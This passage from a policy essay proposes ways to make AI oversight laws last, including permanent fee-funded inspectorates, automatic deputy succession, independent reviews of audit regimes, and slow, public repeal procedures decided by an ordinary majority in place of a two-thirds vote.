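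A sensible AI law could make the inspectorate and the duty to admit inspectors permanent, with a review every two years. It could also let a regulator raise or lower the thresholds and have emergency orders expire within months.

Even a permanent inspectorate needs money and staff. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by defunding it, without repealing the law that created it, and Israel's parliament initially ended its commission by leaving the commissioner's post empty. Congress could fund AI inspectors through fees on developers, so that the inspectors wouldn't depend on a yearly budget vote. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, the $200 million would cover a much larger staff than CAISI's. The law could also let a deputy take over automatically when the top post is vacant.

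The self-interest that worried Riedel can help a measure survive. Auditors who earn their living from compulsory audits will lobby to keep them, and a developer that has already paid for a compliance department has less to gain from repeal. But the same people would defend a useless audit just as hard, so someone with no stake in the result should conduct the reviews.

Making the repeal of an AI law slow and public is safer than requiring a two-thirds vote, which some advocates may want. A two-thirds rule would protect a good law from a hostile majority, but it would equally protect a bad one, including a licensing system that a government had learned to use against its critics. The law could instead require an independent report on the likely consequences of repeal and a three-month wait before the vote, but still let an ordinary majority decide. A later legislature could remove those requirements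 too, but it would have to do so openly.
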